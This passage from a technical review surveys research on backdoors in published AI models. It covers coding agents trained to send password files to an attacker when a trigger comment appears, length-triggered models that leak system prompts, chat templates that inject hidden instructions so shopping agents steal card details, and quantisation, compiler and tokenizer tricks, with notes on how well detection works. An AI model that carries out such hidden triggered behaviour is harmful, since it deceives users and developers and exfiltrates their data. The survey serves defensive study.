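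Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw model into an assistant, so their results do not show that a poisoned web page can lead to a working attack on a finished product. They cite Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoors did survive such training, but in models of up to 7 billion weights and with 0.1% of the pre-training data under the attacker's control. Someone who publishes a backdoored model does not need luck or control over anyone else's training data, because they can keep training until the backdoor works perfectly. The backdoor then only has to survive whatever the developer who uses the model does to it.

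### Coding agents built on a backdoored model

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives the kind of training that companies use to build coding agents. They first trained three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, on 2,345 pairs of recorded working sessions. In one session of each pair, the code contained a particular comment, and the model learned to respond by sending a file of passwords to the attacker. The other session was identical except that the comment was missing, and the model learned to carry on with the task. After this training, all three models sent the file every time the comment appeared.

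The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer might. They fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful sessions without the trigger, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning in which the model tried to repair real software. The model received full reward for a repair that worked, partial reward for one that resembled the correct repair, and no reward if it produced no repair. None of the tasks in the developer's training had appeared in the attacker's training.

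The researchers also prepared a second version of each backdoored model, designed to make the backdoor last longer. They tested every version with the comment at a random place in the session and as early as possible.

| Model | Version | Random place: after fine-tuning | Random place: after reinforcement learning | Earliest place: after fine-tuning | Earliest place: after reinforcement learning |
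|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary backdoor | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | Prepared to persist | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B | Ordinary backdoor | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 7B | Prepared to persist | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B | Ordinary backdoor | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 30B | Prepared to persist | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) had reported a similar result, with reinforcement learning making web and customer-service agents better at their tasks without changing the ASR. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on the task, so if the trigger never appears in training, the model never receives a lower reward for reacting to it. The reinforcement learning also started at one hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate and ran for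 a twentieth as many steps, so the weights had far less opportunity to change.

The increases during reinforcement learning are less certain. A rise from 6% to 12% is six more cases in a hundred, which could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they have not resolved what caused the increases or whether they can be reproduced. An earlier version of the experiment showed a larger rise, from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

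Even an ASR of 7% can be useful to an attacker, because an agent can encounter the same comment many times. If each encounter were independent and had a 7% chance of success, ten encounters would give the attacker a 52% chance of getting the passwords at least once. Real encounters are probably not independent, because an agent that ignores the comment in one file may ignore it in similar ones too. Still, the attacker needs only one success, and the developer is unlikely to notice the backdoor by accident. During reinforcement learning, the models did not send the file in any of the 100 test sessions without the comment.

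The experiment is less convincing for the 30B model, which was already good at repair tasks, than for small models that a developer intends to improve. The 30B model originally solved 101 of 300 repair tasks in a standard benchmark. It solved only 20 after the researchers planted the backdoor, and the developer's training did not restore the lost ability. A developer who compared the download with its published scores would have rejected it. The smaller models did not have this problem, because they had originally solved none of the tasks and the attacker's training data included examples of normal work. The 7B model solved 9% by the end, whether or not the attacker had prepared the backdoor to persist.

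The results also do not support a simple rule about size. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but here the ordinary backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model. However, the 30B model comes from a newer generation with a different design, so size was not the only difference.

### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain a backdoor's survival through fine-tuning by two properties of the published model. The first, backdoor strength, is how strongly the model favours the attacker's output on triggered inputs before fine-tuning. Backdoors that score 100% in a test can differ in strength, because a model that always picks its most likely output will produce the attacker's output whether its probability is 60% or 99.99%. At 60%, however, the probability can fall much less before another output becomes more likely.

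The second property, gradient compatibility, comes from the same dot product as in Kurita and colleagues' attack. Zhan and colleagues divide it by the length of the backdoor gradient:

compatibility = (*g*_b · *g*_d) / |*g*_b|.

In the invented two-weight model, (3, −2) has length √13, or about 3.6, so the compatibility is −5/3.6 ≈ −1.4 in the first case and 10/3.6 ≈ 2.8 in the second. The sign shows whether the developer's first step will weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

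To test the explanation, the researchers made many variants of the 7B model, changing either strength or compatibility while keeping the other within a narrow range. With compatibility near zero, the weakest variants kept an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more of the backdoor, though not always. The versions designed to persist were higher in both properties. In all three models, compatibility was negative for the ordinary backdoor and slightly positive for the persistent version.

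These tests support the explanation but do not fully separate the two properties, because both depend on the same weights. The researchers also measured compatibility on the data they later used for fine-tuning, which a real attacker would not have. For the prepared models in the table, however, they estimated the developer's gradient from separate sessions of the same kind. An attacker who can guess what kind of work the model will be used for can therefore get useful information from public data.

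### Length and fine-tuning as triggers

Fine-tuning erodes a backdoor differently if the trigger is not a word. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model compares tokens through an operation called attention, which does not register their order by itself, so designers add information about each token's position. A model can use this information to learn a rule such as "behave differently once the input reaches 90 tokens", even if every word in the input is harmless.

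The researchers confirmed that position information activates the backdoor by giving a model texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changing only the position numbers. With normal positions, the model assigned 24.2% of the texts to the attacker's class, about as many as belonged there. The share rose to 81.7% when the researchers doubled the gaps between positions and to 100% when they tripled them. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, so the backdoor responds to the distances between tokens.

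Wen and colleagues used programming requests to train a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's confidential instructions, when the input exceeded 64 tokens. To test whether this backdoor would persist, they then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The model still revealed the system prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. It classified news articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

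A few ordinary requests would have exposed this backdoor, because its threshold was 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A longer threshold is easier to miss. In another experiment, the model was meant to email the conversation to the attacker once it grew long enough. It did so in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of the 32 conversations with at least 700. The user activates the backdoor by continuing to talk, so the attacker doesn't have to be present. Wen and colleagues did the fine-tuning test with the model that revealed its system prompt, so the 40% does not apply to the model that emails conversations.

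Fine-tuning can also be the trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally when published but show hidden behaviour once a developer fine-tunes them. *You Are the Trigger* cites this work as an example of a trigger that is not text. The dormant image-encoder backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide* works similarly. Clean training can activate a backdoor because, in the first-order formula, a positive dot product means that every clean step lowers the backdoor loss. An attacker could therefore publish a model whose backdoor is too weak to appear and let the developer's training strengthen it. More fine-tuning might make such a model more dangerous, at least at first.

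### Backdoors for tasks the attacker does not know

The attackers described so far knew roughly what the developer would use the model for. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that don't depend on this knowledge and proposes a defence against them. The attacker ties each trigger to a fixed list of features instead of a label, so any text containing the trigger gets almost the same features, regardless of its other content.

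In a clean BERT model, adding the trigger to a text hardly changed its features, which had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals. In the backdoored model the similarity fell to 0.08, meaning the features were almost unrelated. Different texts containing the same trigger had features with a similarity of 0.99 in the backdoored model, compared with 0.65 in the clean one.

When a developer adds a classification head to such a model, it assigns every triggered text to whichever class covers that point in feature space. As with the Swedish traffic signs of Gu and colleagues, the attacker cannot choose the class beforehand. But an attacker can plant several triggers with widely separated features and, if the finished system is open to the public, test which class each one produces. A spam filter has only two classes, so at least one of a few triggers would probably get spam through.

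Zhao and colleagues' description of these backdoors as staying intact throughout fine-tuning is too strong as a general statement, because aggressive fine-tuning substantially weakened some of Kurita and colleagues' backdoors. They themselves note that fine-tuning shifts the features, so a defence that records the suspicious spot in the downloaded model may later search in the wrong place. The trigger words stay the same, so *Patronus* searches for them instead, which is a form of trigger inversion.

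### How a network represents a trigger

Knowing which parts of a network a backdoor uses can help explain why it survives further training. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, studied a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. During pre-training, the models had learned to continue an English text in French after three particular Latin words. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the path of this trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran the model with a damaged trigger, restored the original values in one part of the network at a time, and measured how much of the switch to French returned.

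The path has three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many small attention units gather the pieces of the trigger into the last position of the text, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any single part adding to it. In the last layer, a block of ordinary units turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

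Inexact copies of the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Five of the six possible orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the pieces within the words stopped the trigger from working. A search that tests only one exact phrase could therefore miss close variants that also work.

Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a layer's values whether the model was processing French or English. Along much of the trigger signal's path, including the middle layers, these classifiers labelled the triggered text as English, even though damaging the signal there stopped the model from switching to French. A defender who watches for signs of the final behaviour inside the network could therefore miss the backdoor until the last layer. Damaging the last position at any layer disabled the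 trigger completely, but also harmed the model's normal abilities.

Antoun and colleagues looked for a more precise target using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's values down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Other features, in the main stream of values that runs from layer to layer, did control the behaviour. Switching off a selected set of these reduced French continuations by 38 percentage points in one test, and by 79 points when the autoencoder had been trained on data with many extra examples of the trigger. An outside inspector who does not know the trigger could not prepare such data, so the lower figure is closer to what they might achieve.

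An earlier Gaperon study by Lasnier and colleagues, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, found that the triggers work through the same components the model uses for ordinary French, not a separate hidden circuit. This may help explain why backdoors can persist. A developer's training is unlikely to damage the components that write French, or those that issue commands in a coding agent, because the model needs them for normal work. To remove the backdoor, training would have to break the connection between the trigger and those components, and data without the trigger does little to change that connection directly. This explanation is inferred from one harmless backdoor, and the Gaperon experiments did not measure it.

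### Why the results differ

Part of the variation comes from how each study defined success. Kurita and colleagues needed only to flip one of two labels, which a weakened backdoor could still do. Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model issued a complete command with the right file and destination, so one wrong token would make it fail. A fall in the success rate from 100% to 20% could therefore reflect less weakening of the backdoor in Zhan's test than in Kurita's.

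The choice of trigger matters because it determines how often the developer's data contradicts the backdoor. A rare word may never appear in that data, but inputs that meet a length condition do appear, along with the correct answers. Wen and colleagues measured this effect by mixing in 100 clean examples that met the length condition while planting their backdoor. The ASR fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length but stayed at 95% when it was any length above a threshold. An attacker can also word a trigger so that it conflicts less with later training, as Cui and colleagues (2026) did in an attack called P-Trojan. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to the 7B coding agent, the ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for their own trigger in the same setting. The ASR was 100% when both the trigger and the weights were prepared to persist.

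More training usually removes more of a backdoor, but the returns can diminish quickly. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model with the ordinary backdoor for another 3,100 updates on the same sessions, which doubled the length of the fine-tuning but lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. They then continued with sessions the model had not seen, and the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 more updates. When they continued with the old sessions instead, the rate stayed at 16%, though they stopped that run after 800 updates. New data therefore seems to help more than repetition. However, the new sessions were also failed attempts at the tasks, while the old ones were successful, so novelty may not be the only reason.

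The effect of similarity between the attacker's data and the developer's is harder to assess. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the two datasets partly overlapped, and the ordinary 7B backdoor kept an ASR of 40% after fine-tuning, compared with 20% in the later version. For the 3B model, the figures were 49% and 8%. The higher figures could mean that an attacker benefits from knowing the developer's data, but the two datasets shared only two complete sessions, so any effect of overlap must have come mostly from different sessions on the same tasks.

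A backdoor can also survive training on very different data, as in the 40% survival after training on news articles. This may be because the gradient from an unrelated task has a dot product close to zero with the backdoor's gradient, so the backdoor changes slowly. New examples of the same kind of work are more likely to involve the same decisions as the backdoor, such as which command to issue next, and may conflict with it more. Nobody has yet tested this by varying only the similarity of the data.

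Backdoors do not always survive further training. Fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the speech backdoor in *You Are the Trigger*, which was trained to respond only to the right speaker, not to withstand further training. The ordinary backdoors in the coding agents were not trained to withstand it either, and they lost most of their effect. In the 7B results, the same fine-tuning left an ASR of 20% for the ordinary backdoor and 74% for the one trained to persist. A developer cannot tell from the outside which kind a downloaded model might have.

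## Experiments with flaws outside the main weights

A developer can check that a downloaded network matches the published one by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. However, a system's outputs also depend on the template that prepares the input, how the layers are connected, any weights the developer adds later and the software that does the arithmetic. Researchers have planted flaws in all of these, usually without changing the main weights.

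### Chat templates

The chat template runs before the network does, so an attacker who controls it can give the model instructions in the operator's name. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, built templates that do this only when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation and π the attacker's instruction, the altered template produces

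π followed by *T*(*m*), if the latest message contains the trigger,

*T*(*m*), otherwise.

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The instruction comes before the operator's instructions, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative.

Fogel and colleagues used GGUF, a format that packs quantised weights, the tokenizer and the template into one file. Changing the template changes the hash of the whole file, but a developer often has no official hash to compare it with, because the GGUF copy usually comes from someone other than the model's maker. Comparing the weights alone would show no difference.

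The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They ran the original and altered templates with and without the trigger in the prompt, using 500 inputs for each combination. In one test, the trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. For example, when the trigger was present, a model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him to be a doctor, but the correct answer is a priest.

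In the other conditions, accuracy differed from the baseline by 1.7 points on average, and by 6 points for GPT-OSS. The altered template produces exactly the original text when the trigger phrase is missing, so these differences must come from the phrase or from chance.

In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models did so in 90% of triggered cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model did so when the backdoor was not triggered. Fogel and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. Success rates differed by less than five points on average, as expected, since each engine runs the template before the network.

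The attack also worked on agents, but its success varied more between models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as online banking and travel booking, triggered agents carried out the attacker's task in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. Fogel and colleagues report that models better at following instructions are more vulnerable, but this is only a correlation, and the Qwen result shows that other factors also affect vulnerability.

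In a more realistic demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker as soon as it reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase normally. It leaked the details in all four triggered trials and in none of the three that never reached a checkout. The trigger was text that checkout forms usually contain, so the attacker did not need to influence the user or the shop.

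Most defences against malicious instructions in agents look for them in emails, web pages and tool results. The template inserts its instruction elsewhere, and AgentDojo's defence had no measurable effect. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, marking off outside text lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral only from 83.0% to 78.7%. A warning against injected instructions lowered it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

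Comparing a template directly with the maker's official version is more promising. Fogel and colleagues wrote a tool for this, but it also flags harmless changes, and many companies customise their templates. They also propose scanning for templates that add instructions when the user's message contains a particular phrase. Such a scan would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but an attacker who expects it can disguise the pattern, and nobody has tested the scan across a whole hub. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the poisoned models the researchers uploaded and later removed.

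*BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes the template inside a tokenizer, so a developer could download the weights from the original maker and still get the backdoor.

### Tokenizers

An altered tokenizer can change the input a network receives even when the user's text stays the same. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes attacks that replace the original tokenizer with one that treats chosen words differently. In a hypothetical example, the tokenizer might give "awful" the number for "wonderful". A film-review classifier would then classify "an awful film" as positive, although its weights are correct. Other words would work normally, so a test would reveal the change only if "awful" appeared often enough to affect the results.

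A newer attack begins with a tokenizer that works normally and causes harm only when a developer combines models. Models from different families have different vocabularies, so a developer who wants to merge them may first move tokens from one model, the donor, to another, the base. Each new token needs a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Common tools find this vector in two steps. They write the donor's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors of tokens that both models have:

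donor vector ≈ β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + …

Then they use the same coefficients β with the base model's vectors for those tokens:

new base vector = β₁*b*₁ + β₂*b*₂ + …

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, exploit the fact that the same coefficients can give a harmless vector in the donor and a harmful one in the base. In an invented example, the two models share the tokens "river" and "lake". The vector for "river" is (1, 0) in both models, but the vector for "lake" is (0.9, 0.1) in the donor and (0, 1) in the base. With coefficients of 3 for "river" and −3 for "lake", the attacker's token gets the vector (0.3, −0.3) in the donor and (3, −3) in the base.

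A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the model's current internal state. A higher score means a higher probability. If the state is (1, −1), the attacker's token scores 0.6 in the donor and 6 in the base. The extra 5.4 makes the token about 221 times as likely relative to any other token. The attack targets the base model's average internal state, so the token scores high after many different prompts. It also keeps the donor's vector away from the directions in which the donor's internal states vary most, so that the donor rarely outputs the token.

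The attacker adds one token and its vector to the donor and leaves the existing weights unchanged. The extra vector changes the donor's weight file, so checking the file against a trusted hash of the original donor would reveal the change. The main experiment tested 20 pairings of small models. In ten of them, the token appeared in at least half of the base's answers to one or more prompt sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's. The researchers also tested one Gemma donor against 13 other models, with a separate token vector for each. For eight of them, the token appeared in more than 99% of answers on average, and in no more than 3% of the donor's answers on any prompt set.

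This attack gives less control than a backdoor that follows instructions, because the attacker chooses only the text of one token. That text could be an insult, a hidden mark or something that makes the answers useless. In the most extreme case, the model only repeated the token, which any developer would notice. In another, the token appeared in 65.8% of answers but made up only 9.4% of the generated tokens, and the answers stayed readable. Tests that score multiple-choice answers could miss the attack. In six examples, moving the tokens without an attack lowered the merged model's accuracy by at most two points, but the attacked version produced the token in at least 85% of answers to one prompt set.

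Liu and colleagues tested whether a developer could remove the token. Fine-tuning with LoRA suppressed it mainly on prompts that resembled the training data. On Wikipedia passages, it still appeared more than 87% of the time, whichever of three training sets the developer used. Merging the result with a clean model preserved the token. Magikarp, a scanner for suspicious tokens, missed it in all 20 small pairings. The researchers recommend isolating or testing new tokens before deployment, which takes much less work than inspecting every weight.

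Tokenizers can also be vulnerable when nobody has tampered with them. Language models use reserved tokens to mark, for example, where a user's turn ends, and a user may be able to forge one by typing something similar. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tests 16,415 variations of these markers' text. Without a defence, 27.3% placed a reserved token in the model's input. An existing defence reduced the rate to 5.1% overall, but only to 18.3% for one Qwen model. The paper's proposed tokenizer reduces the rate to zero and leaves ordinary prompts unchanged. It protects against forged markers but would not reveal a malicious template or tokenizer.

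### Architecture

A developer who distrusts a model's weights may keep only the code that defines its architecture and train it from scratch. This would remove any backdoor in the weights, but *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor in the architecture can survive retraining.

In one experiment, researchers added a second path to an image network. It runs directly from the input image to a late layer and contains a detector made of fixed calculations, so training cannot adjust it. In the first version, each pixel has a brightness *x* from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the detector calculates (*e*ˣ − 1)¹⁰. A white pixel gives about 224, a light grey one with *x* = 0.5 gives 0.013, and a black one gives 0.010. The next step takes the minimum over each three-by-three block of pixels, so the result is large only if all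 nine are white. The network adds this result to the normal values in the late layer. The result is usually close to zero, but a large one overwhelms the layers that follow.

However, white areas are common in photographs and would often activate this detector. This would make the backdoor easy to notice and could cause training to compensate for it. The researchers therefore built a second version that multiplies the output of a white-pixel detector by that of a black-pixel detector. Its trigger is a small checkerboard, which contains both colors.

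The table compares the second version's results on CIFAR-10 with those of two backdoors in the weights. One backdoor used the mislabelled training images of Gu and colleagues, described earlier, and the other came from editing the weights by hand. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10%.

| Backdoor | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
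| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Mislabelled training images | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

For each attack, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 models and reported the best, as a real attacker could. The architectural backdoor's advantage was that it survived fine-tuning on Belgian traffic signs. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared within one pass over that data, and the backdoor from mislabelled images faded slowly.

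The researchers then replaced all the weights with random numbers and trained the network to recognise twelve celebrities. The two weight backdoors had no effect, but the architectural one reduced accuracy to chance. In one example, the network identified everyone as Will Smith. The added values overwhelm the network in the same way whatever the picture shows, but the answer depends on the later weights, which the attacker cannot predict. A door lock with this flaw might therefore reject or misidentify people without letting the attacker in.

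Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting networks with a direct path from input to output and looking for unusual parts, but they did not test either defence. Such parts may be hard for a person to spot. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors made of common components such as activation functions and pooling layers. Only 37% of reviewers in that paper's user study noticed the added part, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025). The survey also reports a 96.2% attack success rate for an architectural backdoor after complete retraining on ImageNet, a large image collection, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary weight backdoor.

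A later attack uses the wiring to target other users of the same server. Servers often process several people's requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently, but the calculations for each request should remain separate. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added connections between these calculations that let an attacker read other users' inputs and outputs or replace their answers. An accuracy test that sends one request at a time could not expose this flaw.

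Küchler and colleagues also developed a defence that follows each user's data through the network's graph of operations and proves that the data cannot affect another user's result. The proof covers every input, so it is stronger than testing examples. But it shows only that requests stay separate, and would not rule out a backdoor that alters the attacker's own result.

### Adapters, merged models and experts

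A developer can introduce a backdoor by adding an adapter to a clean base model. The adapter is a separate file, so the base model's hash remains correct, and a check of the base weights does not cover the matrices that the adapter adds to them.

*LoRATK* (2024) studies an attacker who makes one adapter with a backdoor and combines it with useful adapters that other people have published. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and many task adapters change the attention part. If the backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward part, the attacker can put both sets of changes into one file without overlap. The attacker doesn't need to retrain for each useful adapter or have its training data.

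*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this attack. The backdoor remained active after merging, and task accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of that of the useful adapter alone, which makes the attack hard to notice. Keeping the two parts in separate matrices reduces interference but doesn't rule it out, because the output of one becomes the input of the next when the model runs.

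In another test, *LoRATK* merged an infected coding adapter with a clean mathematics adapter. A backdoor meant to insert chosen content worked in 55% of cases, compared with none for two merged clean adapters. Merging can thus weaken a backdoor but leave it usable.

Merging whole models can weaken a backdoor in a similar way. A common method calculates how each fine-tuned model's weights differ from those of a shared base model, multiplies the differences by a coefficient and adds them to the base. Suppose a backdoor works only if it raises some score by at least 0.5. If the backdoored model raises the score by 1 and the developer uses a coefficient of 0.3, the merged model raises it by about 0.3 and the attack fails. An attacker who expects this can prepare a model that raises the score by 2, so the merged model raises it by about 0.6 and the attack works. These numbers are invented and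 give only a rough picture, because real networks are not linear.

Zhang and colleagues developed an attack for this situation in *BadMerging* (2024). The attacker does not know which coefficient the developer will use, so they train the backdoor to work over a range of coefficients. One malicious contribution was enough to backdoor the merged model, and the existing defences the researchers tried did not stop it.

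A mixture of experts combines several sub-networks, called experts, without averaging them, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has this design, so only a small share of its weights is active at a time. A developer can also build such a model by collecting experts from different sources. A majority of harmless experts does not dilute a malicious one, but the router must select the malicious expert at the right moment for the attack to work. *MoEvil* (2025) shows that one poisoned expert can undermine the safety of the whole model. Tests of ordinary abilities may not reveal the problem, because the router may not send the relevant tokens to the poisoned expert during those tests.

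### Quantisation

Quantisation changes every weight a little, and an attacker can choose the original weights so that these small changes together create a backdoor, even if the person who quantises the model is honest.

Take an invented model with two weights that writes insecure code if their sum is above 0.5. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest whole number. The attacker prepares the model in three steps:

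1. They train a malicious model, with the weights 0.9 and −0.1. The sum is 0.8, so it writes insecure code. Rounding gives 1 and 0, with a sum of 1.
2. They work out which other weights round to the same numbers. The first can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. They train the model to write secure code without leaving those ranges. The result might be 0.55 and −0.45, which add up to 0.10.

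The published model's weights sum to 0.10, which is below 0.5, so it writes secure code. But the weights still round to 1 and 0, which sum to 1, so the quantised copy writes insecure code.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues used the same three steps on real language models, and their examples included insecure code. Real quantization methods use finer rounding steps and often calculate the scale from a block of weights, but the researchers could still calculate an exact range for each weight in the first methods they attacked. They could not do this for the more complex GGUF methods, because changing one weight can affect how others are rounded. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), they estimated suitable ranges from the rounding errors and attacked these methods too.

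Checking the published file's hash would not reveal the flaw, because the attacker prepared that file and the hash would match. Testing the full-precision model would not reveal it either. The developer has to test the quantised copy for the behaviour the attacker chose. This is easier than looking for a secret word, because quantisation itself triggers the flaw and the quantised model can misbehave on ordinary requests.

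Egashira and colleagues also tested adding small random changes to the weights before quantisation. In the example, subtracting 0.1 from the first weight gives 0.45, which rounds to 0 instead of 1, so the sum is no longer above 0.5. The changes have to be large enough to move weights into another rounding range but small enough not to damage the model. An attacker who knows about the defence may keep the weights further from the boundaries between ranges.

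### Compilers

A compiler translates a network into instructions for a particular device and often rearranges the calculations to make them faster. Even if the new order is mathematically equivalent, it can change the result because computers round numbers as they go. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

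Such differences are normally too small to matter, but *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that an attacker can design a network in which they activate a backdoor. The trigger has no effect before compilation but works afterwards, even with an official, unaltered compiler. Testing the original model would not reveal the backdoor, even with the right trigger, so the developer would have to test the compiled version. A different compiler might also give a different result, so comparing compilers is useful.

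A malicious compiler gives the attacker more freedom, because it can add operations that were never in the model. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack that inserts a trigger detector during compilation. The original weights and code contain no trace of it, and accuracy on clean inputs stays the same. Retraining the original network would not help if the developer used the same compiler again.

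### Libraries and random numbers

Libraries are an easier target for an outsider than the model itself, since one project may install dozens of them automatically. Python, the language most AI developers use, lets one package replace another's functions while a program is running. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) used this in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* to add innocuous-looking code that makes a model less robust. Unlike a load-time attack that steals files, this code could just change a calculation so that the network misclassifies slightly altered images more easily. Accuracy on ordinary images might remain normal, so an accuracy test could miss the change.

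You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, targeted the numbers that an image generator treats as random. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image appears. If the sampling method adds no more noise along the way, the result is

image = *f*(starting noise, prompt).

The same weights, settings, noise and prompt always produce the same image. An attacker who replaces the random-number function can supply noise they tested beforehand while leaving the model file identical to the official release.

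You et al. found that three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's image exactly in 100 trials per setting, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical images. The equation already guarantees this when the attacker knows the prompt, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. A second variant fixes the seed, the number from which the random number generator calculates its whole sequence. This variant also gave identical images when the model added new noise during the process.

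The attacker has much less control over the image when the prompt is unknown. At the usual setting for how closely the image follows the prompt, similarity was 0.222, compared with 0.109 for truly random noise. The altered noise may influence the composition, but the user's words still determine much of the picture. The researchers' claim that the attack works independently of the prompt is therefore only weakly true.

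They also call the attack inherently undetectable, which is too strong. Checks of the weights will miss it, but a hash of the installed library could reveal the altered function. A user could also run the same prompt several times, and if the supposedly random images are always identical, something is wrong with the random numbers. An attacker could avoid being caught this way by activating the function only occasionally, but You and colleagues tested the simpler version.

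As a defence, You and colleagues took the starting noise from a hardware device that measures quantum processes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity fell from 1 to 0.183, close to the 0.179 of an unmodified system. The defence worked partly because it bypassed the compromised function, so a trustworthy software source used in the same way would probably have stopped this attack too. Neither would protect against an attacker who can also replace the code that receives the noise. Someone able to run code on the machine may also have simpler options, such as changing the finished image.

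### Which checks would find the flaw

The table summarises what three common checks can do against these attacks. The hash column covers the case where the developer has a trusted hash of the main weights only. The accuracy test uses ordinary inputs, without the trigger if the attack has one. Retraining means further training with the affected part still in place. Entries with "probably" or "may" are inferences from how the attack works, not experimental results.

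| Part | What changes | Would a weight hash reveal it? | Would an accuracy test reveal it? | Would retraining remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Instructions added to the model's input | No | No | No |
| Replaced tokenizer | The numbers that stand for certain words | No | Only if those words are common in the test | It may, if the data contains those words |
| Token added to a donor | One extra token and its vector | Yes, if it covers the donor's original weight file | Often, if the test examines text from the combined model | Only partly |
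| Architecture | Connections and fixed operations | No | No | No |
| Adapter | Small matrices added to the base | No | Probably not | It may weaken it |
| Merged model or expert | Weights from one contributor | No, if it covers only the shared base | Probably not | It may weaken it |
| Quantised copy | Rounded values of the weights | No | Only on the quantised copy, and only if it covers the harmful behaviour | It may, if done before quantisation |
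| Compiler | Order of operations, or added operations | No | No | Not if the compiler is malicious |
| Library | Calculations around the network | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Random-number generator | Noise from which an image starts | No | Only if it repeats the same prompt | No |

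## Experiments with flaws that nobody planted

An attacker can use a public encoder to prepare inputs that fool systems built on it, even if nobody has tampered with the encoder. Researchers have tested how well this works when the attacker cannot see the finished system's weights or training data.

### Matching the features of another image

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested such an attack on systems that recognise faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. Their attacker knows which public model the developer started from and which layers stayed frozen during retraining. To pass for another person, the attacker proceeds in four steps:

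1. They run a photograph of that person (the target) through the public model and record the values at the last frozen layer.
2. They run a photograph of themselves (the source) through the same layers and measure how far its values are from the target's.
3. They change the source's pixels slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, and repeat this 2,000 times while keeping the total change within a fixed budget.
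4. They submit the altered photograph to the finished system.

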